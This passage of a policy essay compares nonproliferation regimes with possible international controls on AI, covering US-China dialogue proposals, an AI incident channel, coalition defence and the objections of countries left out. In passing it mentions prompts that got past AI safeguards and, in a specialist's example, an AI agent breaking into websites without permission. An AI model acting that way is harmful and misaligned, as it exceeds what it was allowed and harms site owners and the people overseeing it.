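Governments have tried to solve a similar problem with weapons materials. In the 1980s Iraq made chemical weapons with ingredients and equipment bought partly from Western companies. Australia brought supplier states together in 1985, and the Australia Group, which now has more than 40 members, keeps common lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment that need an export licence. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before they approve essentially the same sale. This makes it harder for a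 refused buyer to turn to a less strict member.

Seven rich countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit exports of rockets and drones that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. It helped stop the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi involvement. But North Korea never joined, and the regime could not prevent it from selling missiles to Iran, Pakistan and others.

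The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members agreed to attach conditions, including international inspections, to nuclear exports. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan nevertheless ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and had some parts made in Malaysia, which was not a member.

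All three clubs made weapons programmes slower and more expensive, though nobody can count the programmes they prevented from starting. The clubs do little to stop a group that buys its materials in its own country. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, used front companies to buy chemicals in Japan, which belonged to the Australia Group.

Excluded states resented the clubs because the suppliers wrote the rules without them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons also encourage peaceful trade. Many developing countries complained that the clubs took back what these treaties had offered. India, which stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, resented losing rocket-engine technology it wanted for its space programme. Russia cancelled the transfer in the early 1990s under American pressure based on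 the missile regime. India built its own engine and first flew it successfully in 2014.

India later joined the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, which suggests that critics of an export-control group may accept its rules once they have a say in them. But in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, gave India an exemption even though it had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rules then seemed to other countries to depend on friendship with Washington.

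### How AI differs

An agreement to withhold an AI capability is easier to undermine than an agreement to restrict chemical exports. A state that breaks a chemical agreement supplies one buyer with one shipment, but a producer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to everyone, so other producers' refusal to supply that capability no longer achieves anything. Hosted models are easier to control than chemicals in one way, because a producer can close a customer's account but can't take back chemicals it has already delivered.

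Control lists for AI would also go out of date faster than those for chemical weapons. The ingredients for nerve gas in 1985 can still be used to make it today, but an AI capability that only one company has in April may be available in an open model by the end of the year. If a group of states took two years to agree on a list of dangerous capabilities, it would be restricting capabilities already found in models that anyone could download.

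In the Brookings essays on non-state actors, Zheng Lefeng attributes the success of nuclear controls to strict limits on materials, requirements that governments police their own companies, and a shared view among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. He argues that states cannot simply apply this system to AI, which is cheap, commercial and already widely distributed. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that help inspectors find a nuclear programme. He notes that states have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

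### What American and Chinese specialists proposed

The Brookings essays come from an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. Kyle Chan, an American contributor, makes three proposals. The United States and China could agree on common safeguards for models, so that attackers couldn't choose whichever country's AI was less strict. They could share information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts and behavior. They could set up emergency hotlines, because a terrorist or criminal group might disguise an attack on one country as the work of the other.

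Shared safeguards would help most with hosted models. For open-weight models, the two states would also have to agree on which capabilities make a model too dangerous to publish. Such a limit would restrict Chinese companies more, since they publish more of the leading open models.

Sharing information about misuse is hard. A prompt that got past one company's safeguards may get past another's, so a government that reports it also gives its rival a technique for misuse. Many of the users Anthropic has exposed also appear to work for the Chinese state, and Washington would be unlikely to report them to Beijing. Governments that disagree about who counts as malicious could still exchange warnings about ransomware gangs or Islamic State. Chan notes that the United States and China have cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

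The hotline requires the least of either side, because neither has to restrict its companies. Both would also have reason to use it, because neither would want to retaliate against the wrong country.

Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, supports Chan's proposals but wants to start small. He suggests that the two countries adopt similar safeguards for chemical and biological questions in parallel, hold limited technical exchanges and discuss scenarios together, so each can test the other's reliability before it risks much. This suits the two-producer example, where an 80 per cent chance of compliance is not enough. But this approach is slow. If it takes three years to build enough trust for a serious agreement, the models that first worried the two governments will be long obsolete.

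Qi also insists that cooperation must be compatible with economic development. He would target specific dangerous uses and help poorer countries strengthen their institutions, and he opposes broad limits on the spread of AI. Chan worries more about what models will do for a malicious user. The two positions conflict over dual-use capabilities such as hacking.

O'Hanlon doubts that such measures will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against each other. He even suggests that China and Taiwan should find a formula for coexistence that both can accept. Making AI safety depend on such an agreement would delay it for a long time, but he is right that a crisis over Taiwan could suddenly end cooperation on AI.

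### The dialogue announced in September 2026

Washington and Beijing have since adopted a version of Chan's third proposal. They had held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, which Zheng says produced nothing substantive. They tried again in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, and China's commerce ministry called that meeting their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the meeting, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

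Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. In them, both governments mention risks and benefits, but neither promises controls.

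Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a channel for communicating about uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site. But the White House document did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents would trigger its use.

Specialists disagree about what the channel is likely to cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country without permission. He says both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes deliberate attacks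 that use AI.

A channel between the two governments could help with terrorists or criminals only if it covered deliberate attacks as well as accidents. It could then help the governments trace an attack and avoid blaming each other for it, but it would not stop the capability from spreading to attackers in the first place.

In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If both countries used similar tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, each could better judge whether the other's models were dangerous. But similar tests would not commit either government to hold back a model that fails one, and both may be reluctant to reveal how they detect hacking skills that they also want for their own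 spies.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). The most specific result was an agreement, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Even if both governments keep their word, the agreement does not restrict armed groups' use of AI.

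United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of whether it happened or what it achieved. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against using export controls to build a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

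Both governments also say things that make trust harder. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If each state thinks that the leader takes everything, it will be less willing to accept controls that slow its own companies, however much both fear terrorists. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow, but that talking could still build confidence.

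A state may also restrain its own companies for its own reasons, without an agreement. China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, according to *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an opinion piece in the state newspaper Global Times. Charles Li, an analyst at the security research company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking skills as strategic assets. A government that wants to keep such skills for itself will also keep them from criminals. Blomquist and colleagues similarly argue that great powers may supply a global public good while pursuing their own interests.

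Such restraint is less dependable than an agreement, because a government can drop it as soon as its interests change. Export controls also don't restrict domestic users, and a state that keeps hacking skills for its own agencies may pass them to contractors or proxies.

### Allies first, or everyone at once?

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny proposed a "coalition defence", in which the United States would work out the worst that hostile actors could do with advanced AI and prepare defences with its allies. Allies already share secret intelligence, so they can exchange details of attacks and failed safeguards that they would never give to China. British and American government testers examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 together without needing a treaty with China.

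A coalition cannot stop a state outside it from publishing a dangerous model, but it can make that model less useful against its members by fixing security flaws in software, watching for disease outbreaks and protecting power stations. These measures work even if other countries do nothing, whereas a single country's refusal to take part could undermine a ban on dangerous releases.

States outside the coalition can install the software fixes it publishes, but they won't receive its secret warnings. If members become harder to attack, criminals who can target other countries may turn to non-members such as Nigeria or Costa Rica. That harm could eventually spread back to members through shared suppliers and networks, or much faster through an infectious disease.

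China, which prefers to govern AI through the United Nations, sees its talks with Washington as running alongside the UN, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Zheng considers cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient. He wants them to agree first on uses of AI that both find unacceptable, then bring in other states through the UN's new scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI. He cites as precedent a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though he admits it was largely symbolic.

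The UN Security Council also set a binding precedent in 2004, when it passed Resolution 1540 after the exposure of Khan's network. The resolution requires every state, including those outside the supplier clubs, to have and enforce laws that bar non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An equivalent for AI could require every producer state to keep its companies from supplying terrorists and criminals with capabilities above an agreed level of danger.

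Governments have been slow to carry out parts of Resolution 1540, and some lack the staff to do it. A similar rule for AI would have to define danger in a way that still applied to each new generation of models. The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a state's lawful authority. An AI rule with the same definition could exempt contractors such as the consultant in Mali.

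Neither route has the support of both leading producers. An American-led coalition leaves out China, and Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Either country could also veto a Security Council resolution. The UN is most likely to succeed if Washington and Beijing have already agreed on a narrow control, such as stopping AI from helping with biological weapons, and want other states to adopt it. Coalition members can start repairing their own systems without waiting for such an agreement.

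### The objection from countries left out

Controls on dangerous AI can also protect the lead of the countries that produce it. If Washington and Beijing decide which models are too dangerous to publish, countries without frontier AI companies will have to rent the models that the two powers allow. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety requirements could hold back poorer countries' development and preserve old inequalities, and that restrictions on technology transfer could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in November that states should protect everyone's right to peaceful technology and not stretch the idea of national security too far.

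Beijing has its own interest in raising this objection, since American controls are aimed largely at China. But any government that has watched the nuclear club exempt its friends has good reason to suspect that an AI club would do the same.

Producers could respond by offering other states access to AI and help with defence in return for restraint. In the earlier invented example, a limit on AI brought rich country A a net gain of $40 million a year but left poor country B $7.6 million worse off. If A gave B $8 million worth of cheap access to hosted models, security repairs and training, both would gain. A could afford to do this for five countries like B.

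In return, B might screen orders of synthetic DNA, close down resellers that help banned users, and refuse to host companies that want to escape another country's rules. These steps would matter even though B contributes little to frontier AI, because a criminal needs only one country that tolerates him. Rich countries that make few frontier models but suffer many attacks, such as Japan and many EU members, could pay more or offer a reluctant producer better access to their markets.

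The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar trade. Non-nuclear states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, many of them still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side. Access to AI is even easier to withdraw, as the US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. A country that gave up open-weight models for hosted ones would want a guarantee against losing access, such as contracts with several suppliers or the right to keep running an approved model on its own machines. Letting it run the model itself, though, would weaken the control that the trade was meant to secure.

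Competition between China and the United States could improve the terms for countries that import AI. China has offered to help developing countries build up their AI, and the White House promotes exports of American AI. Importing countries can use one producer's offer to bargain with the other, but if they bargain for looser safeguards as well as lower prices, the less careful producer will win their business.

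Some kinds of help are also safer to give than others. Mali's phone-monitoring system began with an ordinary Claude subscription, so promising every government cheap access would mean offering it to those that spy on their own people. Repairs to a water company's software, or a program that screens DNA orders, would be much harder to use against Malians.
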